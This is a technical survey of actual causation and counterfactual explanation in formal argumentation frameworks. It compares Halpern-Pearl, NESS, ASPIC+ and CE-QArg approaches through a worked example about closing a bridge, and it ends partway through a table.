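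Liu and colleagues prove that an accepted argument that has attackers but attacks nothing itself always has a cause made up of other accepted arguments. To prove this, they pick one attacker, here G, and reject every accepted argument that attacks it. G can then no longer be out, so M can no longer be in. Removing unneeded members from the rejected set leaves a minimal cause. The bridge graph shows that the but-for test does not guarantee such a cause.

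Whether A and B in the bridge graph are causes separately or only together depends on the version of the definition. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, introduced the condition that witnesses must keep their actual values. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let them take other values, subject to further restrictions. In his example, a dropped match and a bolt of lightning are each enough to burn down a forest. Under the older versions, the lightning is a cause because it makes a difference when nobody drops the match. The modified version excludes that case because somebody did drop it, so only the pair is a cause, and each member is *part* of a cause. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under his version is a cause under both older ones, so A and B would each be a cause under the older versions.

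Halpern counts it as an advantage that the modified version distinguishes this forest fire from one that needs both the match and the lightning. In that second fire, the match and the lightning are each a cause on their own. The same contrast applies to debates. If M faced two objections, each with a single reply, each reply would be a cause on its own.

### A backup that hides the cause

Witnesses matter more in cases of preemption. Suppose that nobody at the meeting mentions the gauge, and one engineer says instead that the inspectors found worn cables, so the bridge cannot have passed (E). Another objects that the inspectors' notes mention no wear (D), and a third replies that a page of the notes is missing (C). The point that the inspectors skipped the cables (A) still attacks the claim that the bridge passed (G), but it now also attacks E, because the inspectors cannot have found wear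 in cables they never looked at.

```
C ───> D ───> E ───> G ───> M
              ^      ^
              └── A ─┘
```

This graph has the same shape as Liu and colleagues' preemption example. Each row of the table shows the labels after recomputing everything the intervention does not fix.

| | A | C | D | E | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual debate | in | in | out | out | out | in |
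| Reject A | out | in | out | in | out | in |
| Reject A, hold E at "out" | out | in | out | out | in | out |
| Reject C | in | out | in | out | out | in |

In the actual debate, A defeats both G and E. If A is rejected, E no longer has an accepted attacker, because C has already defeated D. E is then accepted and defeats G, so M stays accepted. A therefore isn't a cause under the but-for test, although it is the only accepted argument that attacks G. If A is rejected while E is held at its actual label, G has no accepted attacker, so G is accepted and M is rejected. This makes A an actual cause, with E as its witness.

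C is not a cause because, for any choice of witnesses, G stays out as long as A is in, whatever happens to C, D and E.

Halpern's standard case has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and the bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw.

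As Liu and colleagues' definition is written, however, their preemption example needs no witness, because the second condition allows a suspected cause to become undecided. If A becomes undecided, so do E, G and M, and M is therefore no longer in. Their but-for test misses A only because, following Sakama, it excludes changes to "undecided". The example therefore shows less about witnesses than its place in the paper suggests.

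But the undecided route is a poor reason to call A a cause. M is in whether A is accepted or rejected, so the bridge would close either way. M becomes undecided only because the labelling rules don't consider those two cases separately when A is undecided. The version with E as witness at least shows how A protected M in the actual debate.

### The methods compared

Liu and colleagues compare actual causes with static necessity, sufficiency and closest labellings, and with the *root reasons* of Liao and van der Torre. Root reasons are found by tracing back from the topic argument, through accepted arguments that directly defend one another, to arguments that have no attackers or that ultimately defend themselves. The table adds the but-for test and leaves out rejected arguments and M itself.

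| Method | Preemption graph | Bridge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Root reasons | {A} | {A, B} |
| Sufficient sets | {A}, {A, C} | {A}, {B}, {A, B} |
| Statically necessary arguments | A | None |
| Closest labellings | None | None |
| But-for test | None | None |
| Actual causes | A | A and B together |

In the preemption graph, A meets the static necessity condition for M but fails the but-for test. Defending M requires an attack on G, and only A and E attack G. E has no defence against A, so every admissible set that contains M also contains A. The clerk who writes up the decision must therefore include A in the reasons, even though the decision would have been the same without it.

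On the preemption graph, the actual causes are the same as the statically necessary arguments. On the bridge graph, nothing is statically necessary, but there is a joint actual cause. Every actual cause that consists of accepted arguments lies inside some sufficient set, but a sufficient set need not contain a cause. For example, {A} is enough to defend closing the bridge, but rejecting A does not change the decision.

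Liu and colleagues criticize root reasons for failing to distinguish A from B on the bridge graph, but this criticism is weak because the two replies play identical roles and the actual cause also includes both. The debate with two objections and one reply to each supports a better criticism. Root reasons again return the replies as a pair, so they don't show that losing either one would now be enough to defeat M. Actual causes do show this, because they list the two replies separately.

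### Graphs with several labellings

Halpern and Pearl made their definition for models without cycles, where an intervention has one result. With cycles, an intervention can leave several labellings, so the second condition has a weak version, in which M loses its acceptance in at least one labelling, and a strong version, in which M loses it in all of them. Liu and colleagues base their explanations on the weak version and leave the strong version to future work.

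The weak version fails because it can count an irrelevant argument as an actual cause. Suppose the rival proposals M and N attack each other, A, B and G are as in the bridge example, and M is in under the starting labelling. Suppose also that the graph contains P, a remark about parking that attacks nothing and has no attackers. If P is rejected, the graph still has a labelling in which N is in and M is out, so P meets the weak condition and counts as an actual cause of closing the bridge. A alone and B alone also count as actual causes, although rejecting either one leaves G out.

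This contradicts the paper's proposition that every argument in an actual cause has a path to the topic argument. The proof assumes that if M has a different label after the intervention, the intervention must have caused the change. That does not follow when there are several labellings, because the labelling without M was already available before the intervention.

The strong version excludes P and restores A and B as a joint cause, but it can be too strict. Suppose A and G attack each other, and B decides the conflict against G. Rejecting B leaves three labellings, and M is still labelled "in" in one of them. B is a cause under the weak version, but only A and B together are a cause under the strong version, even though B alone decided the outcome.

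Halpern and Pearl's rule for models with several solutions does better on both graphs. It requires that changing the cause removes the outcome in at least one solution, and that keeping the cause preserves the outcome in every solution. P fails because keeping P does not guarantee M. A and B pass together, with N held at "out" as a witness, but neither passes alone. In the graph where B is decisive, B passes alone.

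Another option is to limit how much a counterfactual may change. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) lets an equation allow several values for the same inputs, and keeps the values that actually occurred unless an intervention gives a reason to change them. Under this approach, M would stay accepted after a change to P. Beckers's models have no cycles, so adapting them to argument graphs would take further work. Liu and colleagues plan to look for conditions better suited to cycles.

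### Could the debate have been in that state?

In the table row that shows A to be a cause, E is out even though both of its attackers are out. No complete labelling of the graph includes this combination, so the debate as drawn could never have produced it.

M could fail in a larger debate, where someone raises an unanswerable objection to A and someone else raises one to E. These additions are the graph edits that correspond to the interventions. Such a meeting is possible, but it differs from the real one by two new arguments, only one of which concerns A. Liu and colleagues call their interventions "purely instrumental" and use them only to probe which labels depend on which. They do not claim that this meeting is a likely alternative.

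The defence is reasonable, but it changes what people can learn from the explanation. If a councillor asks whether the bridge would have closed without the point about the cables, the answer should be "yes". An actual cause instead identifies which argument produced the decision in the debate that took place. If a system reports "A caused the decision" without explaining this difference, listeners may infer that the decision would have gone the other way without A.

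### The same equations, different stories

A more general objection is that equations alone cannot settle what caused what. If we take C as given and allow only "in" and "out", the preemption graph reduces to two rules: E is in exactly when A is out, and M is in when A or E is in. Halpern discusses another story with the same equations. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has acted, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the man lives only because of the antidote, so every version of the definition calls the antidote a cause of his survival. Most people would disagree, since the bodyguard merely cancelled a danger he had brought about himself.

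The bottle and the coffee have the same structure, so a definition based only on equations must treat them alike. Halpern responds by adding information about what is normal. He applies the approach of *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013), in which a witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. The witness in which the assassin poisons the coffee even though there is no antidote contradicts the story, so it is excluded.

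This reply creates a problem for argument graphs. If "normal" means that arguments follow the labelling rules, then a rejected E without any accepted attacker is abnormal, so we also lose the witness that made A a cause. Keeping A as a cause without counting the bodyguard as one would require a standard of normality from outside the graph, which Liu and colleagues do not provide.

The result also depends on how much detail the graph contains. On the bridge graph, M is in exactly when at least one of A and B is in. On the preemption graph, M is in exactly when at least one of A and C is in. Someone who saw only the opening arguments and the decision could not tell the two debates apart. But because the steps in between differ, A is half of a joint cause on the bridge graph, while on the preemption graph A is the sole cause and C is not part of any cause.

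Halpern gets the same shift in the forest fire example by adding a variable for "match but no lightning". The lightning then becomes a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of a cause. He considers this a feature, because a modeller who includes the mechanism evidently cares about it. This reasoning applies less well to a debate, where a note-taker may record an intermediate argument, or merge it with another, without thinking about causes.

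### One joint cause or two separate ones

Under other accounts, A and B would each count as a cause separately. Many of these accounts start from the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a fact is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of actual conditions. A, the point about the cables, is enough by itself to defeat the inspection objection, so it is a necessary element of the sufficient set that contains only A. A is therefore a cause, and so is B by the same reasoning.

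In *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation*, Pisano, Prakken and Sartor (2026) apply a NESS definition of cause to arguments built from premises and rules. In one of their cases, a man died of cancer after exposure to asbestos at three companies, where exposure at any two was enough to cause it. Each exposure is a NESS cause, but none passes the but-for test. Under Halpern's modified definition, each pair of exposures would instead be a cause, since removing any two prevents the cancer. Pisano and colleagues prefer NESS partly because they think the Halpern-Pearl account treats causal laws as strict, whereas legal reasoning needs laws with exceptions.

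They also separate causing an outcome from being responsible for it. In a Wisconsin case, a railway's fire merged with another of unknown origin, and either fire alone would have destroyed the property. Their system counts both fires as causes, then applies an exception that frees the railway from liability if the other fire was natural. It can treat cases like the coffee in the same way. If a sergeant will shoot a prisoner unless a soldier does, both shooting and refusing lead to the death. They accept that either choice would be a cause and deal with the soldier's responsibility afterwards. This is cleaner than changing the definition of a cause to match every judgement about blame.

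The order in which people present arguments can also affect which one counts as a cause. Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System*, applied NESS to argument graphs without cycles three years before Liu and colleagues' proposal. They record this order, which an ordinary argument graph omits. A new argument starts as acceptable, and automatic updates then reject arguments with acceptable attackers and restore those whose attackers have all failed. Suppose the engineers present M, G, A and B in that order. G defeats M, A defeats G, and M returns. When B arrives, G has already failed, so B triggers no update. Under these rules A is the cause of M's acceptance, and B would be the cause if it had come before A.

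The choice of definition therefore determines whether the bridge graph has a joint cause, two separate causes or only the first reply as its cause. Researchers who study causation have no agreed way to make that choice. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one equivalent to Halpern's modified version, and recommends a different one based on sufficiency. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) stops relying on intuitions about examples and derives a definition from the use of causal claims in communicating and learning a model. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and notes that some authors now accept several notions of actual cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right and aims only to show that his is useful.

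By that standard, the choice of definition should depend on the purpose of the explanation. An opponent who wants to reverse the decision needs the joint cause, because it shows that defeating only one reply won't be enough. For someone who wants to acknowledge the engineers' contributions, a definition that counts each contribution as a cause is more useful.

### Finding actual causes by computer

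Liu and colleagues leave complexity and algorithms to future work, but results from outside argumentation partly apply. For models without cycles, Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is an actual cause under his modified definition is NP-complete. For a set of facts, the problem is complete for Dᵖ, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here the NP question is whether some change to the set, with some witnesses, removes the outcome, and the coNP question is whether every smaller set fails to do so. The problem is harder under the original definition, where it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a single fact.

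The Dᵖ upper bound also holds for Liu and colleagues' weak version under complete semantics, even with cycles. One can guess the new labels, the witnesses and the resulting labelling together, and check the equations in polynomial time. The strong version also requires ruling out every labelling in which M survives, so the same reasoning puts its first question in Σ₂ᵖ.

*Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) presents a practical way to check Halpern-Pearl causes in models with two-valued variables, using a solver for propositional logic. The approach should also work for argument graphs without cycles if interventions set arguments only to "in" or "out", because every argument then has one of those two values.

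Pisano and colleagues have implemented their NESS test for structured arguments in Arg2P, a logic-programming system for argumentation. The program collects the arguments that support an outcome, adds the negation of the suspected cause, with further facts if necessary, and checks whether any of those arguments is no longer accepted. In the case of the two fires, it identifies each fire as a cause and finds that neither passes the but-for test.

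## Changing premises and rules instead of whole arguments

Suppose the two engineers who criticised the inspection both took their points from the inspector's log. If the log is a forgery, the point about the cables (A) and the point about the gauge (B) both fail, leaving the objection that the bridge passed inspection (G) unanswered. The bridge graph cannot represent this shared dependence, because its nodes are whole arguments and the log is only a part of two of them. Structured argumentation builds each argument from premises and rules and derives the attacks from their content. A counterfactual can then remove a single premise or rule, or change the priorities.

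### How arguments are built

The most widely studied system of this kind is ASPIC+, which starts from a knowledge base of premises and a set of rules. The premises are either axioms, which cannot be disputed, or ordinary premises, which can. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (Young, Modgil and Rodrigues, 2015) describes a strict rule as one whose conclusion is true "no matter what" if its conditions are true. The conclusion of a defeasible rule is true unless there is a good reason not to accept it. An argument is either a single premise or a rule applied to the conclusions of smaller arguments, which are called its subarguments.

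One argument can attack another in three ways:

- It *undermines* the other by concluding the opposite of one of its ordinary premises.
- It *rebuts* the other by concluding the opposite of something the other derives with a defeasible rule.
- It *undercuts* the other by concluding that one of its defeasible rules does not apply in this case.

An attack on a subargument is also an attack on every argument that contains it. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the subargument it targets is strictly preferred to the attacker, while an undercutting attack always succeeds. The successful attacks, called defeats, become the arrows of an ordinary argument graph, whose arguments are then labelled using the usual semantics.

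In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), everything that can be disputed is an assumption, and each assumption has a contrary. An argument uses rules to derive a conclusion from assumptions. If that conclusion is the contrary of an assumption, the argument attacks every argument that relies on that assumption. Prakken (2023) notes in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics* that variants of ABA can be reconstructed as special cases of ASPIC+.

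### One premise behind two arguments

The following knowledge base produces the bridge graph. It adds a reason for closing the bridge, its age, and makes the log a premise.

```
Ordinary premises
  old    the bridge is old
  pass   it passed inspection
  log    the inspector's log is genuine

Defeasible rules
  r1   old ⇒ close the bridge
  r2   pass ⇒ r1 does not apply
  r3   log ⇒ the inspectors skipped the cables
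  r4   log ⇒ the gauge was faulty
  r5   the inspectors skipped the cables ⇒ r2 does not apply
  r6   the gauge was faulty ⇒ r2 does not apply
```

Argument M applies rule r1 to the bridge's age, and G undercuts M with r2. A and B both start from the log and undercut G, A through r3 and r5 and B through r4 and r6. The premises and intermediate steps are also arguments, but they attack nothing, so the graph can leave them out. As before, A, B and M are in and G is out.

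Deleting only the node A now has no lasting effect, because the log, r3 and r5 are still in the knowledge base and anyone who rebuilds the graph from it gets A back. To remove A for good, we have to remove at least one of its premises or rules, and any of them will do. Li, Cohen and Parsons (2017) point out in *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* that every premise and rule in an ASPIC+ argument contributes to deriving its conclusion, so what is left after removing one is no longer an argument. Removing a premise or rule also destroys every other argument that uses it.

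| Change to the knowledge base | Effect on the graph | M afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop *log* | A and B disappear | Out |
| Drop r3 | A disappears | In |
| Drop *pass* | G disappears | In |
| Drop r2 | G disappears | In |
| Drop *old* | M disappears | No argument for closure |

The premise that A and B share is necessary for closing the bridge, although neither argument is necessary on its own. An opponent who studies only the graph would prepare a rebuttal to each reply, when challenging the log would be enough.

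In the graded version, dropping the log means deleting both A and B, so M falls from 0.42 to 0.10, below N's 0.32, and the bridge stays open. Adding the log to the graded graph as a supporter of A and B instead would understate its role, because a supporter only strengthens an argument that can already stand without it. For example, if the log has strength 0.5 and the base scores of A and B are 0.2 and 0, DF-QuAD still gives A and B their earlier strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. Deleting the log then leaves A at 0.2, and M falls only to 0.18. In this graph, A is a weak argument that the log improves, but without the log nobody would have any reason to believe that the inspectors skipped the cables.

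In the plain graph, a meeting that does not know about the inspection lacks the node G, while one that sees it as no reason against closure lacks only G's attack on M. With premises and rules, the first meeting lacks *pass* and the second lacks r2, so G disappears in both cases. In the last row of the table, nobody has an argument for closure, so M has not lost to an objection. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) describes a system that gives a topic without any argument a different status from a rejected one, and checks whether further premises could still change that status.

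The engineer's silence would have removed A if the graph is meant to contain only what people said, but not if it is meant to contain everything that follows from what the people at the meeting know. Prakken allows for both. Some of his knowledge bases automatically include every available axiom that their language can express, which may suit a system for medical diagnosis or criminal investigation. Others include only the premises and rules that people have put forward, which suits a record of a debate.

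Removing a premise also does not always remove the conclusions drawn from it. If a mechanic had testified that the inspectors skipped the cables, a second argument for the same conclusion would remain without the log, and M would stay in. A graph that merges the two arguments into one node because they make the same claim would not show this.

### Withdrawing a premise or asserting its opposite

"What if the log were not genuine?" can mean that the meeting has no reason to trust the log, or that it knows the log is forged. In the first case, we remove the premise. In the second, we add the premise's negation as an axiom, which undermines *log* and every argument built on it. In the example so far, M is out either way.

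The two readings diverge if a forged log is itself a reason to distrust the inspection:

```
  r7   the log is forged ⇒ r2 does not apply
```

If the meeting has no log, G has no attackers and M is out. If the meeting knows that the log is forged, A and B fail, but r7 provides a new argument against G, and M stays in. The log is therefore necessary for the decision in the first sense but not in the second, so "the decision depended on the log" is ambiguous on its own as an explanation.

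### Changing what outweighs what

Every attack in this knowledge base is an undercut, so preferences do not affect the outcome. They matter once the rival proposal N gives a reason, such as a long detour, and concludes that the town should not close the bridge. M and N then rebut each other. Without a preference, both attacks succeed, so grounded semantics again leaves M and N undecided. If the town ranks the age of the bridge above the detour, only M's attack succeeds, so M is in and N is out. The opposite ranking reverses this result.

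The premises and rules are the same in all three cases. The explanation "the bridge closes because the town puts its age above the detour" therefore identifies a priority that deleting arguments could not reveal. An opponent can also learn from it that new evidence about the inspection may be irrelevant.

Preferences are hard to change one at a time. Young and colleagues explain that ASPIC+ derives its ranking of arguments from rankings of the ordinary premises and defeasible rules inside them. Moving one rule up or down can therefore affect every argument that uses it. Prakken adds that rankings often have to be transitive, so a preference added to settle one conflict can imply others that settle a different conflict the wrong way.

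### Which changes to a graph are possible

Research on plain graphs usually allows any node or arrow to appear or disappear. In *Structural Constraints for Dynamic Operators in Abstract Argumentation*, Wallner warns that someone who edits such a graph can miss dependencies between arguments that the graph no longer shows. In *Comparative Expressivity for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2025) work out these dependencies in ASPIC+. They mark some premises or rules as uncertain and compare the graphs that result from keeping or dropping them.

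Changing premises or rules does not alter the defeats between arguments that are present both before and after the change. Such a change therefore cannot remove G's attack on M while leaving both arguments in place. Changing preferences can remove a defeat between surviving arguments, but not this one, because it is an undercut.

Proietti and Yuste-Ginel also determine when the presence of some arguments guarantees the presence of another. When only premises are uncertain, every graph that contains a set of arguments S also contains an argument X exactly when all of X's uncertain premises occur in arguments in S. If the log is the only uncertain premise in the bridge debate, the graph contains either both A and B or neither. No change to the premises could then produce the debate in the first test of the bridge graph, which rejected A alone.

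When arguments share no premises or rules, deleting them separately is sensible. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that any graph whose uncertain arguments can each be present or absent independently corresponds to some ASPIC+ theory, which gives each of those arguments its own premise or rule. But some other patterns are impossible. For example, no choice of uncertain rules produces every combination of three arguments a, b and c except {a, b}. For a and b to guarantee c only when both are present, c would need at least two uncertain rules without conditions. Each of those rules is an argument in its own right and appears whenever c does, so c could never appear alone.

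Adding arguments has similar limits. Baumann and Brewka's enforcement theorem states that adding new arguments to the graph can make almost any conflict-free set of arguments acceptable. The proof adds a single argument that defeats everything outside the set. Prakken objects that the knowledge base may contain no material for such an argument, or that an argument it must defeat may consist entirely of axioms and strict rules, which nothing can defeat. A new premise can also make other arguments possible besides the intended one.

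An opponent of closure who has r7 in the knowledge base faces this problem. On the plain graph, defeating A and B is enough to make G acceptable. But the premise that the log is forged also creates a new attack on G. Prakken's condition accounts for this when an argument is not yet in any acceptable set under complete or preferred semantics. Such an argument can be made acceptable exactly when some new arguments are compatible with it and, together with it, defeat every objection that the enlarged knowledge base allows.

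This makes the problem computationally harder. Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023), in *On Dynamics in Structured Argumentation Formalisms*, prove that enforcing a chosen conclusion is intractable in ABA in general, although the corresponding problem for plain graphs is tractable. They argue that building the graph discards too much information to predict the effect of later additions. They propose storing each argument's conclusion and vulnerabilities, which in ABA are the contraries of its assumptions. In the bridge example, "the log is forged" would be listed as a vulnerability of both A and B, so the graph would show in advance that one new argument could defeat both. They use this richer graph to identify a class of ABA problems that can be solved efficiently.

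Prakken also notes that one of their theorems, on when an argument can be made acceptable, seems to assume without stating it that suitable new arguments are always available. In his small counterexample, the only argument that could defend the chosen one is itself open to an existing attack. An explanation of the form "this would have succeeded if someone had answered that objection" should therefore specify what premises the answer could have used.

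### Counterfactuals about the world

All these changes concern what people at the meeting know, say or prefer. But working out whether the bridge would have passed if the inspectors had checked the cables requires a causal model of how inspections work. Bengel, Blümel and colleagues (2022) build an argument graph from such a model, using true-or-false variables, in *Argumentation-based Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning*.

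In their example, the coronavirus causes covid, the influenza virus causes flu, and either illness causes fever. These causal links are equations and count as facts. The assumptions concern only the background variables, and they are that the patient has neither virus unless there is evidence to the contrary. The counterfactual question is whether a patient with a fever would still have had it if a vaccine had prevented covid.

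Pearl's standard procedure for answering such questions has three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Find the background assumptions that fit the evidence. Here the fever rules out having neither virus.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for covid with "false".
3. *Prediction.* Check whether fever still follows in every remaining case.

Pearl's twin-network method combines the steps. It makes a second copy of every variable except the background ones, so that one copy describes the actual world and the other the world with the vaccine. Bengel and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in their setting, and they use the twin network to construct the arguments. Three matter here:

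- Assuming no coronavirus, the patient has influenza.
- Assuming no influenza, the patient has the coronavirus.
- Assuming no coronavirus, the patient would have had a fever even with the vaccine.

The first two arguments attack each other, and the second also attacks the third. Stable semantics accepts either the first and third together or the second alone, so the evidence does not determine whether the vaccine would have prevented the fever. If the patient is also short of breath, which only covid causes in this model, a new argument shows, without any assumption, that the patient has the coronavirus. This argument defeats the first and third, so the answer is that the vaccine would have prevented the fever.

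The graph shows both the answer and the objections it had to overcome. But the answer is only as reliable as the causal equations, and a debate about a bridge may never state any. The method also cannot express how likely each possibility is. A later paper by the same team, summarised in FernUniversität in Hagen's *Paper accepted for RATIO 2024* (2024), adds probabilities for the background variables.

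### Causes in legal cases

Courts also ask what caused an event, but they often reason from generalisations that have exceptions. *Causation and Argumentation* (Bochman, Cerutti and Rienstra, 2025) surveys the connections between causal models and argumentation. According to *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and colleagues, 2025), the survey starts from a logic whose causal rules allow no exceptions and leaves defeasible rules to future research. Pisano and colleagues use defeasible rules in ASPIC+ to define *cause-in-fact*, the factual link between an act and a harm that a court must establish before it considers liability.

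Their definition starts from the explanations of an accepted conclusion, each of which is a minimal set of arguments that lets a defender of the conclusion answer every objection under grounded semantics. To test whether a fact is a cause, one adds its negation as an axiom, along with any other facts that are needed, and no more. The fact is a cause if at least one explanation then fails, even if the conclusion is still accepted. This is how the definition handles overdetermination and preemption.

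They apply it to *Saunders v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case. In their simplified version, a driver hit a motorist without pressing the brake pedal, but the brakes were defective and would not have worked anyway.

```
Ordinary premises
  the brakes are defective
  the driver does not press the pedal

Defeasible rules
  s1   the brakes fail ⇒ accident
  s2   the driver does not press the pedal ⇒ accident
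  s3   the brakes are defective ⇒ the brakes fail
  s4   the driver does not press the pedal ⇒ s3 does not apply
```

The only accepted argument for the accident uses s2. The argument from the defective brakes is undercut by s4, since brakes cannot fail if nobody uses them, and is therefore rejected.

Adding the axiom that the driver presses the pedal defeats the argument from s2, so the driver's omission is a cause. The axiom also disables s4, so the defective brakes now lead to the accident. The omission therefore fails the but-for test but still counts as a cause, which agrees with the judges' view. Adding the axiom that the brakes are sound does not affect the argument from s2, so the defect is not a cause.

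This result depends heavily on s4. Without that rule, both arguments would be accepted and the defect would be a cause too, so whoever writes the rules decides which cause preempts the other. Pisano and colleagues partly address this in a second version of their model, which records time and includes a general rule that an action cannot bring about a state that already holds. For example, a man who shoots a victim already killed by someone else does not cause the death, and nobody has to write an exception for that case.

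Absences can also be causes. In an Italian case, parents refused chemotherapy for a child with leukaemia, and the child died. Adding the premise that they consented produces an argument that the child receives treatment and that the rule from leukaemia to death does not apply, so the refusal is a cause. Pisano and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem to count too many facts as causes, but reply that a legal dispute narrows attention to a few candidates, usually the conduct of the people involved.

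In the bridge debate without r7, closure has two explanations, one that uses A and one that uses B. The skipped cables and the faulty gauge are therefore each a cause, as under the NESS test. The log being genuine is also a cause, but denying it removes both explanations and reverses the decision. The definition treats all three causes alike, so a councillor who wants to know which one the decision depended on still needs the but-for test.

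## Changes that would reverse a decision between graded claims

To apply the but-for test to a graded graph, one deletes an argument, recomputes the strengths and checks which claim wins, rather than whether the topic argument is still accepted. In the bridge debate, M ("close the bridge") wins with 0.42 against 0.32 for N ("keep it open"). If nobody mentions the cables (A), only the point about the gauge (B) weakens the inspection objection (G). G then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, M falls to 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, and the bridge stays open. If only B is deleted, M has 0.34 and still wins. If both replies are deleted, M falls to 0.10 and loses.

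Of the two replies, only A is therefore necessary for this decision, although neither is necessary for M's acceptance in the labelled graph. This is partly because A starts out stronger and partly because of N's value. If N had 0.35, A and B would each be necessary. If it had 0.29, neither would be, and only deleting both would reverse the decision.

The result also depends on the semantics. Under the formulas that Kampik and colleagues list, the same deletions have very different effects on M.

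| Deleted | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Under quadratic energy the decision is overdetermined, since only the loss of both replies reverses it. Under the Euler-based semantics, even losing both does not reverse it. An argument's strength never falls below the square of its base score under this semantics, so G stays above 0.64 however many replies it faces, and A and B hardly matter. The claim that the point about the cables was necessary therefore depends on the use of DF-QuAD as much as on the debate.

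Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, score each argument by how much deleting it reduces one claim's lead over another. M leads N by 0.10, and the scores are 0.12 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.08 for G. Deleting an argument reverses the decision when its score exceeds the lead, so only deleting A would reverse it. Yin and colleagues prove that these scores always give the direction in which a deletion moves the lead, whereas scores based on small changes or on Shapley values, which average over many subgraphs, can give the wrong direction.

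### Bringing one claim to a target strength

Deletion is all or nothing, and an opponent of closure may instead want to know how much weaker an argument would have to be. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, leave the arguments and edges alone and look for new base scores that give the topic argument a chosen strength. They define three versions of the problem:

- In the *strong* version, the topic argument must have exactly the target strength.
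- In the *δ-approximate* version, it must reach the target and may overshoot it by at most δ.
- In the *weak* version, it must reach the target and may overshoot it by any amount.

Every solution to the strong version also solves the other two, and every δ-approximate solution solves the weak one. The weak version suits a decision between M and a fixed rival N, because it does not matter how far M falls below N.

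In a graph without cycles, a solution always exists under the usual semantics, because one can give the topic argument the target strength as its base score and set all the other base scores to 0. In the bridge debate, M would then start at 0.32 and no other argument would carry any weight, which would not explain the decision. A useful counterfactual has to stay close to the actual base scores.

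The paper's example is a loan application that needs a strength of 0.5 but has only 0.165. A high salary (0.3) supports the application, but the applicant may be laid off (0.7), which attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score (0.6) attacks the application, and a record of late payments (0.4) supports that attack. Attribution scores identify the credit score as the most harmful argument, but the applicant can't tell from them what changes would be enough for approval. By the DF-QuAD formula, setting both the layoff risk and the late payments to 0 raises the application only to 0.35, so the applicant would also need a better salary or credit score.

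The algorithm, also called CE-QArg, works in small steps:

1. It determines each argument's *polarity* by counting the attacks on every path to the topic argument. An even number on every path makes the argument positive, and an odd number on every path makes it negative. An argument without a path is neutral, and one with both kinds of path is "unknown".
2. It assigns each argument a *priority*, which is 1 divided by the length of the shortest path to the topic argument. The topic argument itself gets a constant greater than 1.
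3. It moves all the base scores at once, each by a small step multiplied by its priority, in the direction that brings the topic argument closer to the target. For an unknown argument, it first tries out a change and follows the measured effect.
4. It recomputes the strengths and repeats the third step until the topic argument reaches the target.

In the bridge debate, A and B are positive for M, G is negative and N is neutral. With a target of 0.32, a step of 0.01 and a constant of 2, the algorithm stops after six rounds. By then it has lowered M's base score to 0.38, A's to 0.57 and B's to 0.47, and raised G's to 0.86. M's final strength is 0.31, and the changes add up to 0.24. Lowering M's base score to 0.38 would have been enough by itself, and that change is only half the total. The algorithm therefore finds a fairly close alternative, but not the closest one.

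Yin and colleagues tested it on random graphs under quadratic energy semantics, with δ = 0.1. They compared it with a baseline that measures every argument's effect in every round, and with versions that add only priority or only polarity. Each row gives averages over 100 binary trees of depth 7 and 100 cyclic graphs with 100 arguments and 100 edges. A counterfactual is valid if it solves the problem.

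| Version | Valid (trees / cyclic) | Total change (trees / cyclic) | Seconds (trees / cyclic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% / 78% | 16.52 / 17.75 | 1.52 / 79.57 |
| Baseline with priority | 100% / 93% | 4.04 / 0.51 | 1.16 / 32.30 |
| Baseline with polarity | 100% / 100% | 22.03 / 1.42 | 0.02 / 1.58 |
| CE-QArg | 100% / 100% | 4.33 / 0.54 | 0.01 / 0.80 |

Priority makes the changes smaller, and polarity saves time because most directions need to be computed only once. Polarity also matters for validity in cyclic graphs. The authors suspect that small errors in the computed strengths of these graphs send the baseline in the wrong direction, making it oscillate around the target.

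The algorithm also works on larger graphs. Trees with two or three branches at each node took less than a second at every depth up to 8. With four branches, the time rose from 2.76 seconds for 5,461 arguments to 36 seconds for 21,845, and every counterfactual was valid. Shifting all the base scores slightly changed the explanations roughly in proportion. But the size of CE-QArg's changes was compared only with that of weaker versions of itself, which doesn't show how close they are to the smallest possible changes. In the bridge example, they are twice as large.

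### Why a stronger argument can first hurt and then help

Arguments with unknown polarity need special treatment because their influence can change direction. Suppose someone at the bridge meeting says the inspection records are unreliable (R). R attacks G because the pass result comes from those records. It also attacks A and B if the evidence about the cables and the gauge comes from the same records. R helps M on the path through G alone and harms M on the paths through A and B.

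| Base score of R | A | B | G | M |
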